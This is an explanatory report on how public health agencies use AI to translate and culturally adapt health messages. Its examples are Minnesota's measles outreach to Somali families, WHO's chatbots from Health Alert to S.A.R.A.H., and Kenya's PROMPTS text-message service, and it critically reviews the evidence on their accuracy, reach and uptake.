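# AI-generated health messages from public health agencies: translation, cultural adaptation and reach among underserved groups

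## Tailored health messages and the ways AI can produce them

Public health agencies publish advice for whole populations, such as outbreak notices, vaccination schedules, heat warnings and instructions for people who may have caught a disease, but it reaches some people far better than others. Underserved groups are those that health services reach poorly because of language, income, place, literacy or legal status. Agencies have long tried to serve them by translating notices and rewriting them for particular communities. This is slow because it requires translators and people who know a community well enough to notice when a sentence won't work.

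Large language models (LLMs) offer a faster way to produce tailored messages. An LLM, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is trained on large amounts of text and writes new text in reply to instructions. An agency can use one to translate an English notice into Somali in seconds, redraft it for a specific community, or answer a parent's question at any hour. Whether the parent then does anything differently depends on many things besides the wording.

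### One measles notice, rewritten

Minnesota had 245 measles cases in 2026 by 3 December, 211 of them in Todd County (MPR News, *Minnesota measles cases rise to 245; most still located in Todd County*, 2026). The United States lost its measles elimination status in November (Zurek, *Minnesota measles cases hit 36-year high as U.S. loses elimination status*, 2026). MPR's reporting does not tie the 2026 cases to any one community, but health workers in the state have been learning how to talk about measles with Somali families since a 2011 outbreak. Their experience shows how translating a message differs from adapting it.

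The starting text is a one-page poster, the Minnesota Department of Health's *Measles Alert* (2024). It describes measles as a very contagious virus that spreads through the air. Anyone who has had neither the disease nor the MMR vaccine (for measles, mumps and rubella) is at risk. Readers unsure whether they are vaccinated should contact their doctor or clinic, and anyone with a fever, rash, cough, runny nose and red eyes should call a doctor right away. The poster also has a line about watching for symptoms when travelling.

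A good translation changes only the language. The department offers the poster in Hmong, Romanian, Russian, Somali, Spanish and Ukrainian on its page *Measles (Rubeola) Basics*, so someone who reads only Somali can learn what the rash means. Translators still have choices to make. The Somali title of the department's video "Protecting Your Child from Measles" uses a Somali name for the disease, *jadeecada*, while the Hmong title keeps the English word "measles". Some words have no counterpart. A speaker named Ashkir told a reporter that Somali has no word for autism, in a story carried by the public radio station WBGO (2017).

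That gap matters because autism is the main reason Somali parents give for refusing the vaccine. Before 2008, more than 90% of Minnesota-born Somali two-year-olds in Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, had received a first dose. By the 2011 outbreak, the figure had fallen to 54%. The outbreak report *Measles Outbreak — Minnesota April–May 2017* attributes the fall to a belief that the vaccine causes autism, a link that studies have consistently failed to find. The word autism does not appear on the poster, so even a flawless Somali translation would not address the main objection.

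Surface adaptation keeps the poster's facts but changes how they are presented. The photograph shows a Somali family, the school becomes a *dugsi* (an Islamic religious school), and a Somali nurse gives the advice on a station that Somali families already watch. For example, the Minnesota Department of Health links to a video by the Islamic Association of North America and the Somali Nurses Association, and to interviews that the nurse practitioner Muna Farah gave to Somali radio and television.

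Adapting the poster in depth means starting from why parents decline the vaccine. Sahan Journal (2024) reported that only 24% of Somali Minnesotan children born in 2021 had received it by their second birthday. Clinicians interviewed for the article described parents who avoided check-ups because they felt shamed. One nurse practitioner, Jamila Abdukadir, lets parents talk first and often points out that the Quran tells people to seek guidance from those who know more about a subject. An imam, Yusuf Abdulle, tells families that he decided to vaccinate his children after an unvaccinated son was diagnosed with autism. A deeply adapted poster might open with a father like him, then discuss summer visits to relatives in countries where measles is common. It might also direct readers to a nurse who will listen to their worries, instead of to "your doctor or clinic" as the original does.

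Health workers differ on how to handle autism in such a message. In Stockholm, where Somali parents feared that their children would "stop talking" after the injection, nurses learned to address the myth directly, and *Exploring nurses' experiences of a tailored intervention to increase MMR vaccine acceptance* reports that this made them more confident. After the 2017 outbreak in Minnesota, outreach workers chose not to centre their message on the absence of a link between the vaccine and autism, according to Children's Minnesota's *Siman Nuurali on efforts to improve vaccination rates in Minnesota communities*. Parents may also have objections that an outsider wouldn't guess. For example, *Measles vaccine coverage among children born to Somali immigrants in Norway* cites a study in which the pork gelatine in most MMR products was a religious barrier. A prompt that asks an LLM only for a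 "culturally appropriate" measles message leaves all of these decisions to the model.

### Surface, depth, and the size of the audience

Resnicow and colleagues (1999) drew the distinction between surface and deep structure in *Cultural sensitivity in public health*. Surface structure is the match between a message and the observable characteristics of its audience, such as people, places, language, music, food and clothing. Deep structure covers the cultural, social, historical, environmental and psychological forces behind the behaviour that the message is about. They held that surface features make people more willing to receive a message and that deep ones make it matter to them. Cultural adaptation covers both. Language is a surface feature, so even perfect machine translation (translation by software, whether a dedicated system or an LLM) is only part of cultural adaptation.

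Kreuter and McClure (2004), in *The Role of Culture in Health Communication*, distinguished several ways agencies can adapt a message to a cultural group. Agencies can change its packaging, cite figures about the group's own risk, change the language, or build the message on the group's values. They warned that translation alone can give people better access to a programme that does not suit them.

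Their review also includes an early experiment that tests surface and depth separately. Kalichman and Coley randomly assigned 100 Black women at a Milwaukee clinic to one of three videos about HIV testing. One had a Black male narrator and another had a Black female narrator with the same script. In the third, the same woman also spoke about what a family stands to lose if a mother goes untested. Among women who said afterwards that they intended to take a test, 63% of those who saw the family version did so within two weeks, compared with 23% for the plain female version and none for the male version. The groups were small, and the percentages leave out everyone who had no intention of testing, so the exact gap deserves little weight, but its direction fits the theory.

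Drawing on cultural values can also make a health message harder to remember at first. Kreuter and McClure report a larger trial in which 1,227 Black women received health magazines tailored to each reader. Some magazines drew on the reader's own health beliefs, some on cultural values such as spirituality and collectivism, and some on both. One month later, women whose magazines used cultural values alone remembered less of the content, but the difference had disappeared by six months. Kreuter and McClure guess that the cultural material obscured the health advice.

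Those magazines are an example of tailoring, which means fitting a message to one person's characteristics or concerns, such as a reply to a mother's question about her son's missed second dose. Targeting means fitting a message to a group whose members supposedly share characteristics, such as a Somali-language poster. People often call both kinds of message "tailored", and the "tailored intervention" in Stockholm was aimed at Somali parents as a group. But a meta-analysis of messages written for individuals provides little evidence about the effects of a poster for a community.

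Targeting depends on defining the group correctly. In a University of Minnesota study, 31% of Somali-Minnesotan children had the measles vaccine by age two, compared with 64% of Ethiopian-Minnesotan children (McDill, 2025, *New study finds significant disparities by ethnicity and race in measles vaccination*). A message for "East African families" would group together two communities with very different vaccination rates. Tailoring avoids this problem in principle, but it used to require collecting data on each reader and writing a separate text for each. LLMs can now do the writing at almost no cost.

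### Where AI enters an agency's work

An agency can use AI to translate a text it has already approved, to draft a new message for a named group, or to answer the public's questions live. These uses differ most in who reads the text before the public does. All three appear in *AI in Action*, a set of slides that the Public Health Communications Collaborative (PHCC) used to train health communicators in September 2025.

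A translation can be checked against the original for errors such as a lost "not", a softened instruction or a wrong number. The City of Minneapolis' *Measles information flyer* tells unvaccinated people who have been exposed to stay home for 21 days, and gives 12–15 months and 4–6 years as the ages for the two doses. A translation that changed "must" to "may", or 21 to 12, would do harm. A bilingual reviewer can catch such errors by comparing the two versions line by line. When a human translator corrects a machine translation before it is used, this is called post-editing. Agencies without a Somali reader sometimes rely on back-translation, in which a person or software translates the Somali back into English to see whether the meaning survived. This catches gross errors but is less reliable for clumsy phrasing, because a good system may turn awkward Somali into clean English. When an agency's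 website offers an automatic translation button, nobody checks the translation before the public sees it.

When AI drafts a message instead of translating one, there is no source text to check it against. The model may get facts wrong or misjudge the audience by relying on a stereotype or missing their main concern. A sample instruction in the PHCC slides asks ChatGPT for a "culturally appropriate" childhood immunisation message without naming a culture. A member of staff normally reads the draft before it goes out, and the same slides call for a named person to sign it off. That person can probably check the vaccine schedule, but someone else is needed to judge whether the draft would insult a Somali father.

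In the National Academy of Medicine commentary *Digital Opinion Leadership in the Age of Social Media and Generative AI*, Murphy-Reuter and Burke-Garcia (2025) list invented citations, missed clinical subtleties and advice that lags behind new evidence as faults of off-the-shelf models in health writing. They recommend purpose-built models instead. Both work on such tools, so they have a stake in the recommendation, but the faults they list are real.

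Live answers are the hardest to control, because no one at the agency sees the reply before the person who asked. Staff can test the system beforehand, restrict the documents it draws on, and read the logs later, but by then a parent may have acted on a wrong answer. Live answers are attractive because the person starts the exchange. Murphy-Reuter and Burke-Garcia contrast the old "push" model, in which institutions send out what they consider important, with a "pull" model, in which people ask for what they want to know. A mother worried about autism can ask about it, which she could not do with a poster.

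### Scripted and generative chatbots

Much of the confusion about live answers comes from the word "chatbot", which covers two quite different machines.

Staff write a scripted chatbot's answers in advance, and users reach them through a menu or a keyword. Reviewers can therefore approve every answer in every available language before launch. The chatbot can still fail by returning the wrong answer, an outdated one, or none. The World Health Organization's COVID-19 service on WhatsApp, Health Alert, was scripted. In a generative chatbot, such as the WHO's later S.A.R.A.H., an LLM composes each answer when the user asks. It can answer questions nobody foresaw and reply in languages nobody at the agency reads, but it can also make unforeseen errors. Some systems combine an LLM with approved text. If the LLM only selects which approved answer to send, the system is still scripted, because the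 public sees only approved text. If it writes a new reply from approved documents, the system is generative.

A large number of people using a scripted menu service doesn't show that generative answers are accurate, and mistakes by a generative model aren't a reason to reject scripted menus.

LLMs may write worse health messages in Haitian Creole or Somali than in English. An LLM learns by predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, typically drawn mostly from the web, where English dominates. Haitian Creole and Somali are low-resource languages, meaning that little digital text exists to train models on, and very little of that text concerns health. The model has therefore seen fewer examples of how a Somali nurse would explain side effects, and a fact it reproduces reliably in English may come out garbled, or not at all, when the question is in Somali. Developers also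 tend to do more of their correction and safety testing in English. Even a grammatical message can carry American assumptions. It may assume, for example, that a parent has a regular paediatrician and health insurance, and expects to be believed. Models have improved quickly, and the size of the gap in a given language has to be measured because it cannot be inferred from these problems alone.

### From a correct text to a vaccinated child

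A health message can improve people's health only if the text is correct and suits its audience, and if people receive it, trust it and act on it. Each of these conditions requires a different kind of evidence.

| Link | How it can break in the measles case | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "21 days" becomes "12 days" | Bilingual reviewers compare texts; clinicians score chatbot answers against guidelines |
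| Fits | The text ignores the fear of autism | Members of the audience rate messages, ideally beside human-written ones |
| Reaches | The family never visits the agency's website | Usage records by language and place, set against the size of the audience |
| Trusted | Parents suspect the sender's motives | Interviews, surveys, experiments that vary the named source |
| Acted on | Parents agree but never book | Randomised trials that follow people to the clinic or check vaccination records |

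A hypothetical example shows why the later links matter. Suppose a message reaches 30% of the families it is meant for, half of those trust it, and one in five of the families who trust it gets a child vaccinated. That is 3% of families. Doubling the reach makes it 6%. A better translation helps only if it raises one of those shares, and a study that scores only the translation cannot show whether it did.

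Reach here means the share of the intended audience that receives a message it can understand, so counting the messages sent does not measure it. In *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health*, Bazzano, Mantsios and colleagues (2025) worry that generative AI will repeat the history of patient portals and telehealth, which disproportionately excluded poorer and older people. The article is a viewpoint that argues from analogy, but the analogy is fair, because a Somali-speaking chatbot is no use to someone who never opens it.

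People tend to be more persuaded by sources they consider expert and trustworthy, and they often rate a source more favorably when it seems similar to themselves, according to research reviewed by Kreuter and McClure. A person can also show that they have been vaccinated themselves, which a chatbot cannot do. When one mother raised a specific fear about the vaccine, Jamila Abdukadir showed her own vaccination record on her phone, and the mother accepted the vaccine, Sahan Journal reported.

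The last link is uptake, the share of people who do what the message recommends. Surveys often measure intention instead, since it is much cheaper to ask people what they plan than to find out what they did, but people may not follow through. Some women who saw the male narrator in the Milwaukee videos said they would take an HIV test, but none of them had done so within two weeks. Sometimes the obstacle is unrelated to the message. After federal immigration authorities began a crackdown in Minneapolis, many residents were afraid to leave home, let alone seek medical advice, according to the Daily Pioneer's *Fear among Somali community compounds public health woe*, a reprint of an Associated Press story from early 2026.

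## WHO chatbots during and after COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) has offered the public both scripted and generative chatbots. Health Alert, a scripted service on WhatsApp, passed 12 million users within a month of its launch in 2020. It was followed by HealthBuddy+, which let people type questions but replied with stored answers, and Florence, a talking avatar. S.A.R.A.H., a generative prototype from 2024, had about 40,000 users and is no longer open to the public. Most of the published numbers about these services are user counts, which provide some evidence of reach, though weaker than it seems, and almost no evidence of whether people understood or followed the advice.

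### Health Alert: a menu on WhatsApp

WHO launched Health Alert on 20 March 2020. Users texted "hi" to a Swiss phone number and received a menu. *How WhatsApp became the tool of choice for WHO's COVID-19 messaging* (Cheney, 2020) lists some of the options: the latest case and death counts, myths and facts, and where to donate. Choosing an option brought up text that people had written beforehand.

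Health Alert was a menu-based service that predated ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and no LLM composed its replies. Some descriptions of it could suggest otherwise. Arfon Consulting's *WHO launches a WhatsApp chatbot to warn people about COVID-19* (2020) calls the service "AI enabled" but explains a few lines later that it doesn't respond to natural language or to users' questions. The supplier, Turn.io, advertised "machine learning technology". WhatsApp's own announcement was more exact, describing a service that "responds to a series of prompts", meaning menu choices. Health Alert's popularity is therefore evidence only that people will open a menu from WHO during a pandemic.

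The service started in English only. WhatsApp promised all six official United Nations languages within weeks, and Arabic, French and Spanish followed. In late April, Turn.io announced the next additions, Hindi, Italian and Portuguese (Yeats, in *Hindi, Italian and Portuguese languages added to WHO Health Alert*). This brought the total to seven, but Chinese and Russian, which WhatsApp had also promised, were still missing. A year after the launch, Mitgang, Blaya and Chopra (2021) still counted seven languages in *Digital Health in Response to COVID‐19 in Low‐ and Middle‐income Countries*.

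Adding a language to the chatbot was easier than keeping every version current. COVID-19 guidance changed every month, and each change had to reach every version quickly and accurately. Andy Pattison, WHO's manager of digital solutions, told Cheney that "harder than launching it is keeping it alive and current and exact." A scripted chatbot needs this upkeep for as long as it runs, and each added language increases the work.

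### Twelve million out of two billion

By 17 April 2020, Health Alert had reached more than 12 million people on WhatsApp, according to AIS Channel's *WHO's Facebook Messenger Chatbot to combat COVID-19 misinformation* (2020). Yeats gave the same figure about ten days later, so either growth had slowed sharply or the figure was already out of date. WHO advertised the service as having the potential to reach 2 billion people, in a description reproduced in ALNAP's *WHO COVID-19 Health Alerts via WhatsApp* (2020), and 12 million is 0.6% of that potential reach.

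Twelve million people in four weeks is still a lot for a health agency. The 2 billion figure is a problem because it was only the number of people who used WhatsApp. It included people who read none of the seven languages and left out everyone without a smartphone. Mitgang and colleagues repeat the figure in an article in which they also warn that access to digital health tools is unequal by income, place and gender.

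Some of those 12 million may have been people whom other channels miss. The Commonwealth's *Commonwealth urges use of World Health Organization Whats App service* recommended Health Alert partly because people use WhatsApp where data connections are poor. That is a reasonable argument for choosing WhatsApp, but the total number of users cannot confirm it. A breakdown by country, language, age or sex would at least show who the users were.

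A total also counts someone who looked at the menu once the same as someone who came back every week. Most users seem to have been closer to the first kind. Pattison told Cheney that people tended to try the service for a day and then stop. WhatsApp's rules made this worse because WHO could not message people who had stopped writing to it, so someone who used the service only in March did not get its later advice. Pattison's team was asking WhatsApp for permission to send notifications.

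Whether people washed their hands more or stayed at home is a separate question. Gustav Praekelt, whose organisation helped to build Health Alert, told Cheney that the real test is whether reading the information changes what people do. He compared Health Alert with MomConnect, a South African messaging service for pregnant women, where success depends on the health of mothers and babies as well as on sign-ups.

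Malawi's health ministry also ran a COVID-19 chatbot on WhatsApp. It recorded 347,117 accesses between May 2020 and May 2023, according to *Describing a National Chatbot Deployed by the Ministry of Health in Malawi*, and most of the activity was people looking up case statistics. The total does not show how rarely people used the chatbot to report symptoms. It received two such reports, while the national health hotline took 2,196 calls from people with symptoms. The two services may have had very different audiences, but Malawians who felt ill seem to have wanted to talk to a person.

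### HealthBuddy+: typed questions, stored answers

WHO's European office and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, launched HealthBuddy+ in May 2020. The people who ran it wrote the fullest account of it, Rambaud (2023).

Unlike Health Alert, HealthBuddy+ accepted questions in the user's own words. One real question was how long to wait after full vaccination before planning a pregnancy. Software classified the question's intent, meaning what the person wanted to know, picked out details such as a place or a symptom, and retrieved the matching stored answer. Users could also choose from a menu of questions. WHO's *HealthBuddy+* (2022) describes this as using artificial intelligence and machine learning to answer questions, which is accurate but incomplete. HealthBuddy+ was a scripted chatbot, because machine learning only chose among answers that people had written.

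Such a system fails when it misreads a question and sends the correct answer to a different one. Rambaud does not report how often that happened, or whether the rate varied by language. The missing comparison between languages matters more for underserved groups, because a classifier needs examples of how people phrase things in each language.

The first version covered English, Greek, Italian, Kazakh, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Rambaud puts the later total at 16 languages, and WHO's 2022 case study puts it at 20. The number of answers grew from about 20 to more than 200 in a year and a half. Two hundred answers in 16 languages is 3,200 texts, any of which might go out of date when the guidance changed. The regional translation service was fast and cheap, but staff in each country still had to check technical terms and awkward phrasing, so in effect every language had a bilingual reviewer.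 The project's managers treated this extra work as unavoidable.

HealthBuddy+ also adapted content to places. Its answers could point people to national hotlines and local websites, and health ministries could embed the chatbot in their own pages. Staff in 15 countries and territories advised on which channels people there used. (For Health Alert, the suggestion to use WhatsApp came from Mark Zuckerberg, who ran the company that owned it.) The user counts up to 24 January 2023 show how much this mattered:

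| Channel | Users of HealthBuddy+ |
|---|---|
| Web, including national websites | 3,771,918 |
| Viber | 521,874 |
| Mobile app | 135,776 |
| Telegram | 69,184 |
| Facebook Messenger | 2,872 |
| WhatsApp | 905 |

That makes about 4.5 million, 84% of them on the web. The web figure may overstate use, because the table does not separate people who asked something from people who only opened the chatbot. Among the messaging apps, Viber had more than 500 users for every WhatsApp user. HealthBuddy+ joined the apps on different dates, which probably explains part of the gap, but an agency that relied on WhatsApp alone would have missed many people in this region.

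The project had no outcome evaluation. Rambaud's article presents lessons the project team gathered in weekly and monthly meetings, and ends with a call for research on the project's impact. Its one claim about performance is weakly supported. The team attributes a decline in questions after an initial surge to the bot becoming smarter, but people may equally have lost interest, as they did with Health Alert.

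The more convincing benefit was to the agencies, which could learn what people were worried about from the questions typed into the chatbots, even those that went unanswered. Agencies cannot get this information from posters. Staff in Bulgaria translated the questions and answered the common ones on national television and in webinars. Colleagues in Uzbekistan turned them into social media posts.

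### Florence

Florence was WHO's first digital health worker with a face. *A Medical Ethics Framework for Conversational Artificial Intelligence* describes it as an assistant for quitting tobacco that WHO later updated with COVID-19 advice. According to WHO (2024), it also covered vaccines, healthy eating and physical activity. The New Zealand company Soul Machines built the avatar, which looked like a young, nonwhite woman. Florence did not run on ChatGPT. WHO presents it as an earlier version of S.A.R.A.H., which is true of the avatar and the purpose, but the system that generates the answers changed completely. Experience with Florence is therefore not evidence that S.A.R.A.H.'s answers are accurate.

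### S.A.R.A.H.: how it worked

WHO released S.A.R.A.H. (Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health) on 2 April 2024. It was WHO's first test of generative AI for advising the public. It was available in English, Spanish, Russian, French, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Portuguese, and covered smoking, alcohol, stress, diet and exercise. These are not emergency topics, so even a very favorable evaluation would not have shown how such a system handles guidance that changes monthly.

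WHO shared the instructions for its chatbot, S.A.R.A.H., with a team at George Washington University, who summarised them in *Assessing the Adherence of ChatGPT Chatbots to Public Health Guidelines* (Abroms, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025), a study of advice on quitting smoking. S.A.R.A.H. had a small library of WHO documents, including a toolkit for quitting tobacco and a guide to coping with stress. When someone spoke or typed, the system looked up relevant passages and an LLM from OpenAI composed a reply of 45 to 70 words. This method, retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to keep a model close to approved sources. The instructions also specified a non-judgemental style, a follow-up question and a fixed refusal for anything off topic.

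The avatar, again from Soul Machines, spoke the reply aloud. With the user's permission, it also used the camera to detect and respond to their facial expressions. WHO told Bloomberg that it deleted the recordings after 30 seconds.

Sources differ on which model wrote the chatbot's answers. Bloomberg's report, *WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information* (Nix, 2024), named GPT-3.5, whose training data stopped in September 2021. Abroms and colleagues list GPT-4o mini, a newer model. WHO may have switched from one to the other. The chatbot did not name its model, so users could not tell which one they were using. Test results for one version may not apply to the next.

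WHO warned users of S.A.R.A.H. that the answers "may not always be accurate". Its launch statement went much further. A forum post, HIFA's *WHO's 14th General Programme of Work 2025-2028 (3) Artificial Intelligence (3)*, quotes WHO as taking "no responsibility for any conversation content" and adding that this content in no way represents its views. People had a reason to listen to S.A.R.A.H. because it came from WHO, so it was odd for WHO to disown what the chatbot told them. Health Alert did not have this problem because its messages were in WHO's own words.

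### What it got wrong

Bloomberg's report describes three failures, of which only the first was a false statement. When asked whether US regulators had approved the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, S.A.R.A.H. replied that it was still in clinical trials, more than a year after its approval in January 2023. When asked whether hepatitis deaths were rising, it could not give details from a recent WHO report until the user prompted it again. This failure is arguably more embarrassing than the first, since the missing facts were WHO's own. S.A.R.A.H. also could not tell a radiologist where to get a mammogram in Washington, DC.

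Journalists found more serious faults. MIT Technology Review reported that S.A.R.A.H. had listed nonexistent clinics in San Francisco, with names and addresses. Politico's *The WHO's broken bot* (2024) describes hours of testing in which the chatbot often gave contradictory answers to the same question. When testers described chest pain, it offered to find local doctors, then changed the subject to the benefits of quitting tobacco. It tended to answer questions about suicide with the number of an American helpline, wherever the user was. Health Action International, a Dutch advocacy group, asked WHO to take the chatbot down.

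The helpline error bears most directly on adaptation. HealthBuddy+ met the same need with a stored list of local numbers, a simple method that works. A generative chatbot could use such a list too, but someone has to compile it for every country and make sure the model doesn't give numbers that aren't on it.

Journalists look for failures, so their reports can show that an error is possible but not how common it is. Abroms and colleagues come closer to a rate. They put 12 popular Google searches about quitting smoking to S.A.R.A.H. and to ChatGPT with no special instructions beyond a length limit, then scored each reply on nine items. S.A.R.A.H. met 72% of the items and plain ChatGPT 48%. The study reads this as a sign that purpose-built chatbots may do better than general ones. The item scores, converted here from percentages into numbers of replies, suggest a more modest conclusion:

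| Item | S.A.R.A.H. (of 12) | Plain ChatGPT (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to handle cravings | 6 | 7 |
| Professional counselling | 10 | 9 |
| Support from family or friends | 7 | 8 |
| Nicotine replacement | 7 | 6 |
| Other prescription medicines | 2 | 1 |
| No misinformation | 11 | 9 |
| Clear language | 12 | 11 |
| Empathy | 11 | 1 |
| Encourages further conversation | 12 | 0 |

S.A.R.A.H. scored 43 out of 72 on the six items about content, and plain ChatGPT scored 40. S.A.R.A.H. was warmer and asked follow-up questions, as instructed, and this accounted for nearly all of its overall lead. Warmth may well help someone quit, but it doesn't make the advice more accurate. The most common fault was leaving out standard advice, especially about prescription medicines. Such omissions are harder for users to notice than false claims.

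The test was small, with each question asked once and only in English. Neither Bloomberg nor Politico reports trying the other seven languages either. This is a large gap in the testing, because the service was promoted for being available in eight languages.

### Equity claims and the data behind them

On its *S.A.R.A.H* page, now written largely in the past tense, WHO claims that the chatbot "helped expand access to trusted health information, especially in underserved or remote communities". It also calls the project a proof of concept for how AI can support health equity. The page gives no user numbers, breakdown by country or language, or evaluation results.

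Abroms and colleagues cite WHO for the only usage figure, more than 40,000 users since the launch. Health Alert had 300 times as many in its first month. The comparison is a little unfair, because people are more likely to seek advice in a pandemic than to seek tips on healthy eating. Still, 40,000 users worldwide is weak support for a claim about expanding access, and nothing published shows how many of them were underserved. It is doubtful that many were among the hardest to reach, because the service's eight languages are all major world languages. A parent who reads only Somali, for example, could not have used it.

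The closest thing to an independent look at equity is a case study by van Kolfschooten, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots for promoting healthy habits*. They tried the chatbot themselves and showed it to 25 young people, aged 16 to 23, recruited through community centres in Rotterdam. Its first answers often assumed a user from a high-income setting, and it tailored its advice only when explicitly asked. It seemed able to offer some cultural detail, such as regional foods. The young people found the answers long, repetitive and too general, and some disliked having an avatar watch and listen to them.

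Twenty-five young people in one Dutch city can't represent remote communities, and their comments about S.A.R.A.H. were a by-product of a larger study of health apps. But the comments suggest that the design gives adapted answers only to people who already know what to ask for, and generic answers to everyone else. A separate study in Nigeria and Kenya has since compared the cultural fit of S.A.R.A.H.'s messages with that of human-written ones. That comparison doesn't show whether people in either country used S.A.R.A.H.

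The same case study found no sign that WHO was actively monitoring the chatbot's performance. Users could fill in a general survey but had no clear way to report a harmful answer. As far as outsiders could see, WHO was falling short of its own published guidance on the ethics of AI in health, which calls for continuous monitoring.

S.A.R.A.H. was still running in early 2025, when the Rotterdam groups tried it. WHO now describes it as "not currently in active public deployment" and gives no date or reason for the withdrawal. On the project's page, WHO says that the project gathered data and lessons, and recommends it as a case study for anyone building something similar, although they would need to see the data.

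## Services in daily use and whom they reach

Few published studies cover AI tools that public health agencies actually use. Harrison, Tatton and colleagues searched for such studies in high-income countries for *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice* (2026). They screened 5,400 records from January 2020 to July 2025, read 155 in full and included eight.

Their rules partly explain the low number. They excluded outbreaks, clinical settings and poorer countries, as well as any tool that agencies had not used in practice, even if a randomised trial had tested it. But they allowed small pilots that could have affected the public, so eight is still very few.

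Four of the eight reports are about chatbots:

| Chatbot | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maya, for a nutrition programme in Texas | Interviews with 19 mothers | Quicker than phoning or visiting a clinic |
| S.A.R.A.H., from WHO | Replies to 10 false health claims | Often failed to address the claim |
| CareCall, which phones isolated people in South Korea | Interviews with 21 agency workers | Wider monitoring, more work for staff |
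| Chloe, for COVID-19 questions in Canada | Accuracy tests | 82% in English, 71% in French |

Harrison and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They describe the chatbot S.A.R.A.H. as ineffective, but that judgment is based on ten statements that researchers had GPT-3.5 write, and no members of the public took part. The same researchers warned that S.A.R.A.H. could erode trust in WHO, which is a reasonable worry, but they did not measure trust. The favorable result for Maya comes from 19 interviews in 2022. The two studies are too small and too different to weigh against each other.

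Chloe, included here despite the exclusion of outbreaks, performed worse in French than in English, although French has plenty of digital text. It was also worse in French at recognising questions it couldn't answer (71%, against 91% in English). The technology dates from 2020, so we can infer little about current models from the size of the gap.

There is far more research on what chatbots write. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, covers 286 articles, of which 64% evaluated the chatbots' output.

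### Staff who draft with AI

Little is known about how often agencies' own staff use AI to draft public messages. Harrison and colleagues say in their methods that they would have included, for example, a report from an agency that had used ChatGPT to help write public-facing policies, but none of their eight reports fits that description.

Public health agencies probably use AI to draft messages much more often than the literature suggests. The PHCC training described earlier was teaching health communicators to draft with ChatGPT by September 2025. Staff can draft with a chatbot without launching a new public service, and the finished notice rarely shows how it was written. Harrison and colleagues suggest that smaller teams may be using AI without publishing anything about it. Formal rules, such as Healthdirect Australia's translation policy, show what an agency permits, but its staff may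 work differently.

This gap also affects research that compares AI messages with official ones, because a recent leaflet that researchers treat as human-written may be partly written by an LLM.

### PROMPTS: questions by text message in Kenya

The best-documented service in daily use is PROMPTS, run by the non-profit Jacaranda Health, which sends free text messages to pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya and answers their questions. Citizen Digital reports in *PROMPTS* that Jacaranda works with the health ministry and county governments to offer the service in public health centres. Ochieng’, Hariharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring the implementation of an SMS-based digital health tool* that women receive the messages from their county government.

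The question-answering part began by accident. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that a network of clinics set up automatic appointment reminders, and women began replying with questions, such as whether they could eat avocados. Jacaranda first hired nurses to answer them. The service now operates in 24 counties and gets about 15,000 questions a day, up from fewer than 100.

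A woman usually enrols at a clinic, giving her phone number, due date and preferred language. She then receives reminders and advice timed to her stage of pregnancy. She can text a question from any basic phone in English, Swahili or Sheng, a Nairobi dialect that mixes the two. Software works out what she is asking and flags about 7% of messages as potentially urgent. These go straight to a nurse, who can read the woman's earlier questions and phone her.

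The software answers most of the rest and passes some to the human helpdesk. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the main trial of the service, puts the automated share at roughly 86%. The Rockefeller Foundation, which lists Jacaranda as a grantee, puts it at about 70%. At 15,000 questions a day, that would leave between 2,100 and 4,500 for people to answer. NPR reports a team of 18 nurses, so each would handle between 117 and 250 a day. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different years, but the helpdesk is clearly overstretched.

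About 1,050 of the daily questions would be flagged as urgent. This figure does not include urgent messages that the software treated as routine. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher whom NPR interviewed, asked whether anyone would catch such a mistake, and how quickly. Jacaranda says that its nurses audit the answers, but publishing the share of urgent messages missed in each language would address his concern much better.

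It is also unclear how far PROMPTS is a generative chatbot. In the trial, software similar to HealthBuddy+ assigned each message an intent and a priority, then sent automated guidance. The trial finished before ChatGPT appeared. By 2026, Smisha Agarwal, a digital health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, was describing the technology to NPR as an LLM. Even if the current system uses an LLM, the trial is not evidence about answers composed by one.

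### Growth, cost and slow replies

PROMPTS had reached a cumulative 4.4 million mothers in four countries by 20 November 2026, according to *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026). NPR gives an estimate of 700,000 users a year.

Jacaranda has expanded to parts of Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania and built versions for speakers of Twi and Hausa. These versions needed local content as well as translation. Jay Patel, Jacaranda's technology director, told NPR that anyone who answered a Kenyan question about nutrition with the Nigerian answer would "get laughed out of the room".

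The service is cheap, although Jacaranda's estimates of its cost have risen. Vatsa and colleagues cite 74 cents per woman for her whole time on the platform, while Williams reports a more recent figure of about $2.50. The two figures may not cover the same costs. NPR notes that keeping so many people involved improves accuracy but makes the service more expensive.

Williams also describes two faults that testing the answers would have missed. In Ghana, response times rose from under 2 seconds to 45 seconds over a month. About 5% of the 27,000 mothers there had no recorded pregnancy status, and the system kept retrying their records, which slowed replies for everyone. Ordinary outage monitors did not detect the problem.

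The other fault distorted the usage figures. In 2024 Jacaranda noticed that a small group of mothers had each sent more than 100 questions in six months. It found from the logs that they were resending the same question because nobody had answered it yet. The daily total of questions can therefore rise because a service is getting worse. Jacaranda retrained the model to handle more topics, and waiting times fell.

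### What the PROMPTS trial found

Vatsa and colleagues ran their trial in 2021 and 2022 at 40 health facilities in eight counties. They randomly chose which facilities would offer PROMPTS to pregnant women, enrolled 6,139 women, and surveyed them by phone late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after birth. Several of the researchers work for Jacaranda.

The trial combined its outcomes into six scores. Five improved by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a woman from the middle of the comparison group to about the 53rd percentile. Some individual results are easier to picture:

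| Outcome | Without PROMPTS | With PROMPTS |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of labour a woman could name | 1.81 | 2.04 |
| At least four antenatal visits | 78% | 82% |
| Recommended number of postnatal visits | 41% | 48% |
| Sought care for a danger sign in pregnancy | 54% | 56% |
| Sought care for a danger sign in the newborn | 22% | 23% |

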